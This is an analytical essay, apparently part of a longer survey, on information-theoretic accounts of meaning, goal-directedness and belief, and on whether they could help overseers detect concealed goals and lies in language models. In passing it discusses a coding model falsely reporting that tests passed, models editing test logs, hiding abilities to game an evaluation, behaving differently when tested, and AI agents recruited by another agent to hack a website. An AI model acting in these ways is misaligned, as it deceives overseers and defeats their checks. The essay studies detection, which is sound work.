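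The formal definition uses the joint distribution of the system's state X and the environment's state Y at the start, the dynamics that carry both forward to a later time τ, and a *viability function*, V, which measures how well the system is maintaining itself at that time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the system's entropy as V. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium, so a bacterium whose atoms could be in almost any arrangement is almost certainly dead.

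One removes all the information by replacing p(x,y) with p(x)p(y), which makes the system and environment independent at the start, and then running the same dynamics. The loss of viability is the *value* of the information. One can also remove only some of the information by treating certain states of the environment as the same. The amount of semantic information is the smallest mutual information that leaves viability unchanged.

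In their worked example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent knows where it is, so the agent has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. It can eat food up to one step away, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or within reach. These possibilities have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and their entropy is 1.37 bits, which is the amount of semantic information. The other 0.95 bits make no difference to the agent's survival.

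Kolchinsky and Wolpert also describe a variant of the agent that walks away from the food. It has the same 2.32 bits of information about the food, but this information reduces its viability and so has negative value. Their measure improves on mutual information, which can't distinguish someone who follows a signal from someone who does the opposite. They treat negative value as misrepresentation, but this seems wrong, because the agent's information is accurate and its mistake is to walk the other way. Similarly, a constant liar's reports about food would have negative value for listeners who believed them but positive value for those who assumed the opposite. The measure shows whether information helps its user, which depends on the user's response as well as the reporter's honesty.

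Researchers have since applied the method to several simulations. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) added noise to a simulated forager's sensor and measured how long the forager lived. A little noise made almost no difference, but beyond a threshold the forager's expected lifetime fell sharply. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), a study of bacteria that swim towards nutrients, reports that viability rose roughly in proportion to information when food was scarce. When food was plentiful, information above a certain level brought little extra benefit. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) extends the approach to a model planet and the life on it.

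### Is survival the right standard for a trained model?

Over an hour, the file that stores a language model's weights survives whether or not the model's activations match the world, so by this standard the activations carry no semantic information. Over several years, developers tend to keep the models that people use and retire the others. Information that helped a model please its users would then count as semantic, including information about which false statements they liked to hear.

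Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist chooses the viability function and the timescale, although they hope more objective methods can be found. They defend survival as a standard because it applies to any physical system and because nearly every other goal requires it. This defence is reasonable for organisms, but a model can be deleted even if it performs its task perfectly.

Other papers have used different standards. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) allows viability to be measured as the energy a system saves or the carbon it gains. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) includes the goals of an engineered system in the definition. A model's training reward could also serve as the standard, but it would be a utility function supplied from outside, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid.

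*Cognition spaces* (2026) keeps viability as the basis of agency but distinguishes artificial components that are instruments of human agency from artificial agents that are viable in their own right. A chatbot that runs only when someone sends it a message looks like an instrument. An AI agent that had to earn the money for its own computing would be closer to an organism, so survival would be a more natural standard for it. But that standard would identify what the agent needed to know, which could differ from what it claimed.

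### What training selects for

Training is a more promising source of function. Developers usually train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its parameters to reduce a measure of error. This is a kind of learning, though it doesn't involve a population of competing models. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several theories on which learning is enough to give something a function. One of them, from the philosopher Justin Garson, requires only that some items persist while others don't, and the items don't have to be copied.

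It is harder to say what the training selects for. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then tune it with other objectives, such as the approval of human raters. They may also want something that none of these objectives fully captures. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count, since it changes what the model does without changing its parameters.

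These possibilities lead to different conclusions. Suppose a coding model reports that its program passed all the tests when the tests never ran. The report is false regardless of the model's history, because English words get their meanings from the people who use them. Suppose researchers then find an internal state that leads the model to make such reports. During training, three things nearly always occurred together when this state was active: similar text usually reported success, raters approved of such a report, and the tests had passed.

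| What training selected for | What the internal state means | The state in this case | The false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Text like this usually reports success | True | Misleading by accident |
| Pleasing raters | A rater would approve of a report of success | True | Deceptive, if approval depended on raters believing false reports |
| The developer's aim of accurate reports | The tests passed | False | An honest mistake |

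The first row seems the most plausible for a model that has only learned to predict text. The philosopher Karen Neander argued that vision represents objects, not the light they reflect, because evolution selected responses to the light as a means of responding to the objects. Pre-training reverses this order. A model may learn to track facts about the world, but training rewards this only as a means of predicting the next word. Neander's rule was for perception, but if it applies here, it suggests that the model's states are about text.

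Tuning can change this. Harding cites Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's suggestion that tuning encourages models to perform tasks that involve the world. The success of a coding model that is rewarded only when its reports match a log of the tests depends on what happened to the program. But if raters reward it without ever looking at the log, its success depends on what they believe, which supports the second row.

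The third row relies on the developer's intentions. Mann, following Millikan, accepts that a device can get its function from what its maker meant it to do, as a hammer does. The developer's intentions may therefore give the whole model the function of reporting accurately. But nobody designed the internal state, and most developers wouldn't know it was there, so their intentions probably don't determine its content.

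### Testing for representation

Harding sets out three criteria that researchers can apply to a model's internal activations. The activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

To test whether activations carry information about a property, researchers train a probe to predict the property from them, then try it on new examples. The probe's average error, measured as surprisal, can't be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains given the activations. If the property has 1 bit of entropy and the probe's error is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it.

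To test for use, researchers alter the activations to carry less of this information and check whether the model does worse at the task. Nobody knows exactly how the rest of the model extracts information from the activations, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe less certain. She favours simple probes as stand-ins for this process. The change must also leave other information intact. For example, if a model has to choose between "wave" and "waves" after "the man with the children", erasing whether each noun is singular might also erase which noun is the subject. Researchers then couldn't tell which loss made the model do worse.

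Neither test can show that an activation is false. A probe's error stays the same if researchers swap the names of the two labels throughout, and its certainty doesn't depend on whether it is right. Misrepresentation requires a standard of success. On Harding's account, activations are incorrect if they lead the rest of the model to treat the input as having a property it lacks. In her hypothetical example, a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb.

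Harding specifies the task instead of trying to discover it. This works well for grammar, where researchers know what they want the model to do. For the coding model, however, specifying the task as "report accurately" or "win approval" would mean choosing one of two rows of the table, and so deciding in advance whether the state was false.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that the possibility of misrepresentation shouldn't be a requirement for representation. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. A map that shows only the highways correctly can serve a driver well if she never leaves them. Yetman instead requires internal states that carry information about a feature, that the system can exploit, and that play a causal role in robust behaviour related to that feature.

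Yetman argues that language models meet these conditions at least sometimes, because they can handle cases they could not have memorised. For example, researchers gave a model 60 pairs of colour codes and names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. When they rotated all the pairs, so that each code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%. With random pairings it scored 13%.

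This is good evidence that the model had learned how colours are related. It also shows that those relations don't determine which code goes with which name, since the model did equally well with both sets and needed the 60 examples to know which was in use. Yetman leaves open what language models represent and whether their representations amount to beliefs. The four conditions can establish that a state is about whether the tests passed, but an overseer looking for lies also needs to know which value of the state means they passed. Harding's third criterion seems necessary for that. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for beliefs, but only because its own standards already require beliefs to be accurate.

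### Whether an overseer could read off function

PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* identifies indeterminacy as the main objection to these theories. The usual example is a frog that snaps at flies. On Millikan's theory, the state that triggers its tongue means "food", because food is what kept its ancestors alive. On Neander's, it means "something small, dark and moving", because that is all the frog's eyes can detect. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has therefore made a mistake on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. Both theories can be consistent with the frog's entire evolutionary history, so further facts about that history wouldn't decide between them.

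The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to show how much these answers can differ. Kimu climb a hill every morning because they enjoy seeing something red at the top. This happens to keep them away from predators in the valley, which is the only reason the trait spread. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in them means that there are no predators around. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would walk to it. An overseer could therefore predict a kimu's behavior better by taking the state to mean "red". The same is true of a model that was rewarded in training for one thing but learned to respond to another.

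Duplicates raise a different problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defenders of teleosemantics tend to accept that two physically identical beings can have states with different contents. Two developers could use different rewards and, by an extraordinary coincidence, end up with identical models. If both models falsely reported that their tests had passed, one might be deceiving its users and the other making an honest mistake, although they would behave identically in every future situation. That difference could matter for assigning blame, but it would not help predict what either model would do. So nobody could determine the content from the weights and activations alone.

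Developers have an advantage over biologists because they can keep a record of the rewards and run the training again with changes. For the coding model, they could add cases in which the tests fail but similar text usually reports success, or in which the log contradicts what raters believe. If the internal state followed the log in those cases, that would be evidence that it had come to track the tests. But changing the training also changes the model's history, so the new model's state might have a function that the original model's state lacked.

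Someone also has to know the right answer in the added cases. That is easy when there is a log, but overseers most need help with claims they can't check. For those claims, rewards can depend only on what raters believe, so training doesn't push a model to distinguish the truth from what raters would accept.

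## The case that having a goal is being well predicted by one

Teleosemantics explains content by a system's history, which an overseer may not know. Daniel Dennett's account of goals needs only the system's behaviour. People often predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and believes certain moves will help. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, which means interpreting something's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent". If such predictions work well, he thinks we are justified in saying that the computer wants to win, whatever is going on inside it.

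The view that having a goal is being well predicted by one gives information theory its best chance of defining a property that overseers care about. Better predictions lower the surprisal of what happens, so researchers can measure in bits how much better they predict a system's behavior by supposing that it has a goal. If the view is right, this improvement measures the goal itself, not just a symptom of it.

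Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, considers the stance increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking the website Hugging Face. They got this goal from another AI agent, not from a human. Levine thinks that people who object to describing AI agents this way deserve exact definitions of "goal" and "belief", and asks how much of an agent's goals and beliefs an observer could recover from its behaviour.

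### Agents and devices

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with the physical stance, which predicts what something will do from its physical make-up. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room to be warm" are about equally simple. For a network that plays Go, "it wants to win" is a much simpler description than a list of its weights.

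Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They consider two sets of hypotheses about a system. Device hypotheses are rules for reacting to inputs, and agent hypotheses each combine a goal with a method of planning. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the two sets give to the system's actions, and neither set was more likely beforehand, then Bayes' rule gives:

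P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion rules. An agent wants one of the balloons and takes the shortest route to it, apart from occasional mistakes. The table shows their results converted to bits, where a lower figure means a better prediction.

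| Path | Surprisal if a device | Surprisal if an agent | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device |

The direct path to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypotheses by about 900 to 1. But the method only compares two explanations, and both can be bad. It gives the random mover a 92% probability of being a device, although predicting each direction with equal probability would have given a surprisal of only 200 bits.

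The answer also depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If agents must keep the same goal, the device hypotheses do better, at 93.0 bits to the agent hypotheses' 132.9. If agents may change goals, the agent figure falls to 43.7 bits, and the agent hypotheses do much better.

The observer could not avoid such choices simply by including every rule that a computer could follow and giving shorter programs a higher probability, because one of those programs imitates agents. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device would then add at most the length of that program to the description, however long the observer watched. They suggest also penalising slow programs. But their scheme does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might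 then look like an agent unless the observer penalised agents too. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

### Goals as falling entropy

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, makes a proposal that needs less from the observer. A self-driving car can start from many places and still reach the same car park, so the entropy of its position falls. Samengo argues that goals and falling entropy always go together, and that the final states show what the goal is. The observer must see more than one trip, with the car arriving from different places and in different traffic.

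The laws of physics are reversible, so information about the starting state must still exist somewhere. Samengo imagines a box of gas with two chambers and a small door between them. A demon opens the door only for molecules moving from right to left, until all of them are on the left. If each molecule was equally likely to start on either side, the gas has lost one bit of entropy per molecule, and an observer could say that the gas had the goal of shrinking. But the demon's memory now contains the missing information. If the observer treats the gas and the demon as one system, entropy hasn't fallen and the goal disappears.

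This is close to a grade (a) measure, since it needs only probabilities and a decision about where to draw the system's boundary. It also detects goals almost everywhere. A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so it would have the goal of getting there. Samengo accepts that someone could see a goal in any local fall in entropy, but thinks people do so only when the goal gives them a simple description that predicts well. If the demon sometimes stopped working, "the gas wants to shrink" would no longer predict the gas's behavior reliably.

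The size of the fall in entropy doesn't identify the goal. The renaming proof implies that a demon driving the molecules to the right would reduce their entropy by the same amount. To identify the goal, one has to look at where the molecules end up.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with random behaviour instead of a set of mechanical rules. To score the mouse in their example, they start with a causal model of three variables: the side the cheese is on, the mouse's step and whether it gets the cheese. They then suppose the mouse is trying to maximise some utility function U.

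This doesn't yet predict what the mouse will do, because it might be good or bad at getting what it wants. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, they therefore find the most random policy (rule for choosing actions) that achieves it. These policies assume as little as possible beyond the mouse's level of success. The score is how much better the most accurate of them predicts the mouse than a uniform guess does:

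MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ (log π*(D | what the agent observes) − log 1/n) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, and π* ranges over the most random policies. The sum is over every decision D, and n is the number of options at that decision. MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

For a single choice, π* gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). β represents how reliably the agent picks better options. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is infinite, it always picks the best option. When β is negative, it tends to pick worse options.

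Suppose cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, and the mouse steps towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction is the policy that also steps towards it 90% of the time, which has β = ln 3, or about 1.10. Its average log probability is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or −0.469 bits. A uniform guess averages −1 bit, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.531 bits.

Now suppose the mouse steps away from the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction has β = −ln 3, and the score is again 0.531 bits, as it was for the coin reporters who were wrong 10% and 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues say in a footnote that this result fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident, but that one could make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random. This mouse would then score −0.531 bits.

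β was positive for one mouse and negative for the other, so its sign distinguishes them, but that sign depends on which utility function someone chose. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying U by any number except zero, including −1, doesn't change the score. Ignoring the scale of U makes sense, because an older method that uses U without adjusting β would rate a mouse as more goal-directed if someone doubled the utility of cheese. But this score also ignores the sign of U, so wanting cheese and wanting to avoid it count as the same goal.

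They also prove that the score is zero for random behaviour and for outcomes that the agent can't affect.

### When nobody knows the goal

An overseer may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues then take the highest score over a class of utility functions. The overseer can name just a variable, such as the users' preferences, and consider every utility function defined on it. For the mouse, there are effectively only three: one that favours cheese, one that favours no cheese and one that is indifferent.

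This version of the measure depends least on meaning. Renaming the values of the chosen variable wouldn't change the score, because the class would still contain every utility function. The score measures how strongly behaviour is organised around the variable, and the utility function that achieves the highest score suggests what the system is aiming for.

The researchers tested both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid in which an agent tries to walk from one corner to another without falling off a cliff. Wind sometimes blows the agent towards the edge. To search for unknown goals, they trained a small neural network to represent the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

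The first experiment increased the share of the agent's moves that were random. At the smallest share, the agent scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best function the search found. Both scores fell almost to zero as the share grew.

In the second, the agent followed the best possible policy, and the researchers widened the area that counted as the goal.

| Squares in the goal area | Score for the true reward | Score for the best function found |
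|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal generally gives a lower score, because more policies do well at it, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to achieve it. The search can also miss the highest-scoring function. With one goal square, the function it found scored lower than the true reward.

With four goal squares, the agent always headed for the nearest ones, so a utility function that rewarded only those predicted its behaviour better than the reward it was built to maximise. On Dennett's view, the narrower goal is therefore the better candidate for the agent's goal. But if someone blocked the nearest squares, an agent that planned for the true reward would head for the others, so the goal that best fits a system's past behaviour can be a poor predictor of what it would do in a new situation.

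### What someone has to supply

| Measure | What someone must supply |
|---|---|
| Fall in entropy (Samengo) | The system's border and the variables to track |
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | The possible goals, a planning method, a set of reaction rules and prior probabilities |
| MEG, known goal (MacDermott and colleagues) | The decision and outcome variables, a utility function, a baseline and a way to try other policies in the same environment |
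| MEG, unknown goal (MacDermott and colleagues) | The same, with a class of utility functions instead of one |

The choice of variables can determine the result. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, if the class of utility functions is wide enough, any system whose actions are fully determined by what it observes gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness towards those actions. A language model would score highly for "wanting" to write exactly what it writes, which doesn't help identify its goals. Leaving out a variable that the system cares about lowers the score, so they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

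The score also depends on the baseline. Suppose the cheese is on the left in 90% of trials, and a mouse always turns left out of habit. It gets the cheese 90% of the time, so it scores 0.531 bits for cheese without ever looking for it. The mutual information between the cheese's side and the mouse's step is zero, because the step never varies. A baseline that included the mouse's preference for the left would remove the apparent goal, but someone would have to think of including that preference.

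### Separating goals from planning

These measures also assume something about how an agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They are concerned with machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they want.

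Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation (its policy π), but nothing else. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy. The proof is short: choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Such planners seem absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. So the authors measure how simple each pair is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three odd pairs that fit any agent. For a mouse that always steps towards the cheese, they are:

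- The mouse wants nothing, and its planner produces these steps regardless.
- The mouse wants only to take exactly these steps, and it always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The mouse wants only to avoid taking these steps, and it always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These pairs are simple because a little code can build each one from the simplest pair that fits. A few lines apply that pair's planner to its reward function, which gives the policy, and a few more turn the policy into any of the three odd pairs. The shortest program for each odd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair, however complicated the agent is.

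Every pair (p, R) also has a reversed version, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Applying −p to −R gives p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π. A mouse that wants cheese and plans well therefore behaves exactly like one that hates cheese and always chooses the actions that serve its preferences worst. The two descriptions differ by only two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity hardly favours either.

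Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd pairs are nearly as simple as possible, but they only conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complicated. In support, they note that a reasonable account of a person has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected the price people would pay for chocolate more than the price they would pay for wine, and the account would have to include that difference. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and sometimes change when someone rephrases the question.

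A critic can reject the conjecture by arguing that human behaviour is complicated, perhaps because complicated desires and biases produce it. The shortest program for the behaviour might then be the one that describes those desires and biases, and the odd pairs would be slightly longer because they are built from that program. This reply is fair, but the sensible pair would be only a few lines shorter than the odd ones, and a different programming language could reverse the order.

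Another reply is that the same argument would show that simplicity is no help in finding the laws of physics, which few people believe. One could also describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a "law" that produces the entire recorded history. The cases may differ, though. We have good reason to think that physical laws would still hold if the universe had started differently. It is less clear that a brain or a neural network contains a reward function that would stay the same if its planning changed.

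Dennett's followers could say that if two pairs predict equally well, there is no fact about which is right. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* allows that this may be true of beliefs. But the difference between the pairs matters in practice. If developers improved the planning of the mouse that hates cheese without changing its desires, it would start to run away from cheese. Similarly, developers who make a model better at planning need to know which parts of its behaviour come from its goals.

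Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people can judge one another's aims only because they share what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, which they did not learn from observation. MEG also contains such assumptions. It allows only planners that favour either better or worse options to some degree, which rules out the first odd pair. Excluding the agent's own actions from the outcome variables rules out the other two. The reversed pair, with U and β both negative, remains. Adding a sign by hand removes it by assuming that agents try to get what they want.

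For animals, such assumptions are often safe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes beliefs, desires and actions as three parts of a single explanation. We can assume that a dog wants food, so its actions show where it thinks the food is. With language models, researchers are often unsure of both the desires and the beliefs, and can rely only on the actions.

### Goals that no test separates

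A concealed goal is a problem for MEG even if we assume that the system plans well. Suppose two utility functions give the same value to every outcome that can occur in a set of tests. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both. The most random policies that achieve each level of utility are also the same, so any system gets the same MEG score for both goals.

For example, a coding model that picks a working repair over a faulty one 90% of the time scores 0.531 bits for the goal of making the program work. If it can't edit the log during testing, the log shows success exactly when the program works, so the model also scores 0.531 bits for the goal of making the log show success. The two goals predict different choices only when the model can edit the log.

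Neither MEG nor any other quantity can distinguish two models with identical test records, even if every action and outcome is labelled, just as none could distinguish the mistaken coin reporter from the lying one.

A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues offers limited help with detecting goals that lie far in the future. If a system can affect next month only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next month's. Overseers therefore wouldn't have to wait a month for evidence, but they would have to track everything about tomorrow that matters to the goal. A system that is waiting for the tests to end also may not be steering towards anything unusual yet.

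Overseers can also add tests in which the suspected goals would lead to different actions. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent acts optimally, generalises perfectly to new environments and can be placed in any environment the experimenter designs. They doubt that these conditions hold for language models. The last condition would fail if a model could tell tests from real use, because testers can't create a situation in which nobody is testing the model.

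Knowing the goal doesn't always make a system predictable either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI competently maximises a known target, and ask what its past behaviour shows about its choices in a new setting. In their example, a medical AI knows how well each of two treatments works for ordinary patients, whose blood pressure varies naturally. It then has to choose between the treatments for patients who are also taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

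They describe two models of the disease that the AI might have learned. Both match everything it has seen, including a success rate of 40% for treatment A and 60% for treatment B. But for patients on the drug, the first model predicts 20% for A and 80% for B, while the second predicts 80% for A and 40% for B. An AI that had learned the first model would choose B for these patients and one that had learned the second would choose A, even though nothing in their earlier behaviour would distinguish them.

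Bellot and colleagues also work out what an observer can still conclude. In this example, the past data guarantee only that B's success rate for patients on the drug is between 40 percentage points below A's and 80 points above it, so the observer can't rule out either choice. In other cases the limits are narrow enough to exclude an option, especially if the new condition was already common in the data. An overseer might therefore be able to rule out a particular dangerous action without knowing exactly what the system will do.

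### Goal-directedness in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures confuse wanting something with being able to get it. They instead measure how fully a model uses its abilities for a task it has been given:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

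Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, which it can measure only roughly. Random choices would give towers averaging 15 cm, and full use of its measuring skill would give 18 cm. If its towers actually average 17 cm, it has gained 2 of the possible 3 cm and scores 0.67. A model whose towers averaged less than 15 cm would have a negative score. The sign comes from the task, which specifies that taller is better.

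The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing each ability separately, for example by asking the model only to find the height of one block. In early 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only a little.

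This measure covers goals that people give a model, not goals it may have of its own. A low score could mean that the model is careless or that it is pursuing something else. A model could also get a high score dishonestly by hiding its measuring skill in the separate test. The researchers would then set the standard too low, and ordinary performance on the full task would look like maximum effort.

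In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), neural networks used agents' actions to identify what the agents were pursuing with 98–100% accuracy. They identified the agents' belief systems, meaning how the agents interpreted their objectives, with at most 34% accuracy. Helpful behaviour was particularly hard to interpret because agents with different values could behave equally well, which fits the argument about concealed goals.

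Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that such scores measure an objective property, raise further objections to MEG, some of which seem weak. In one, they imagine a grid with no cheese, where every path is equally good for getting cheese, and object that a mouse wandering at random then looks just like one trying its best. But MEG gives both mice a score of zero, which is right if the score measures evidence of a goal.

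The measure is harder to apply in the example with two mice. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, its best response depends on whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, an observer needs to know what each thinks the other is thinking. The calculations quickly become too large to carry out, and the usual ways to simplify them add further assumptions about how the mice reason.

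They also doubt that researchers could settle the matter by looking inside a system. Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and part of the goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might look for cheese but notice only that it is looking for something yellow. To test the idea, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

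That result shows less than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. Someone could probably identify a network's task by testing it on examples of both tasks. The experiment shows that one way of reading weights failed, but the networks may still differ in what they learned to do.

Arghal and colleagues had more success with activations, the internal values a model computes as it runs. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid GPT-OSS-20B was navigating. The best probes identified about 70–75% of the squares correctly. They usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but were poor at locating walls.

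The researchers then checked the model's wrong moves against this reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of them would have been right on the map. They conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. A measure based only on behaviour would treat both kinds of error as weak goal-directedness.

This evidence is suggestive, but some wrong moves would match the map by chance, because at least one of the four directions is always best. Across all moves, the model followed the best route on the real grid about 87% of the time and the best route on the map about 83% of the time. Assuming that the model saw the grid correctly therefore predicts its moves slightly better, which favors that assumption by Dennett's standard. The researchers think the map may do worse because it puts the agent and the goal in single squares, while the activations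 show only roughly where they are. When the researchers allowed for several possible positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did, though extra positions also make it easier for a move to count as correct.

They also found signs of planning. A probe trained on activations recorded after the model had finished reasoning predicted the model's next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But altering activations had an effect only when all the layers were changed at once, not just one, so it is still unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes found.

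The researchers could train the map probes because they knew where the goal square was in every grid. An overseer searching for a concealed goal would have no labelled examples unless she already knew the goal or had planted it.

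## Can unlabelled internal structure show what a model believes?

Detecting lies raises a similar difficulty to detecting concealed goals, because an overseer can't call a model's output a lie without knowing what the model believes. Asking the model doesn't solve this, since a model that lies about the facts can also lie about its beliefs. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* points out that a language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money.

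Researchers can record every activation inside an open model. If the statistics of those activations contain the content of the model's beliefs, the right search might find it without anyone labelling statements as true or false. On the standard view, any such search would still need a person to supply some of the information.

### A search without truth labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known attempt, a method called *contrast-consistent search*. It relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. This avoids the need for truth labels, which people have to supply, and nobody has reliable ones for the hardest questions.

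The method starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" Researchers write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, because otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word. They then train a probe to turn each version's activations into a probability that the answer is true. If these probabilities are p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No", training minimises the average over all questions of:

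loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would achieve that, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. The table shows the loss for a single question.

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
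| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Burns and colleagues tried the method on ten sets of questions and six models, all now long outdated. One of the models had been trained on most of the test material. Across the other five, the method's probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 83.7% for probes trained on labelled answers. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both possible answers were equally common, were right 67.2% of the time.

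Another test began the prompt with absurd answers to other questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have known better than it said, or the unusual prompt may simply have confused it, since putting correct answers in the same place had a similar effect on the models.

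Logic may also have contributed less than it seemed to. Burns and colleagues took the difference between each pair of activations and split the questions along the direction in which these differences varied most. This method scored 70.1% without using either term of the loss.

### Which side is true?

Suppose a probe is perfectly consistent, so that p₋ = 1 − p₊. Replacing each probability with one minus itself then swaps the two, so "Yes" gets the old p₋ and "No" gets the old p₊. They still add up to 1 and the smaller one is unchanged, so the loss is the same, as in the first two rows of the table. A probe that marks every truth as true therefore has the same loss as one that marks every truth as false.

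This is the renaming proof again, with "true" and "false" as the names. At least one label has to come from outside, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their loss doesn't supply it. In their tests, they scored each probe both ways round and kept the higher score, which takes one bit from the correct answers. (It also flatters the method slightly. On a test set of 400 questions, a probe that guessed at random would score about 52%.)

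They suggest a way to avoid even this. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. Whichever side the joint statement falls on is the false side. But this test depends on knowing what "and" means. If true and false swap places throughout a language, "and" and "or" swap too, so the test works only for someone who already knows which word is which. Researchers do know this, and they also know that "Yes" and "No" are opposites, which they need to know to write the questions. But they know both from what English words mean, not from the activations.

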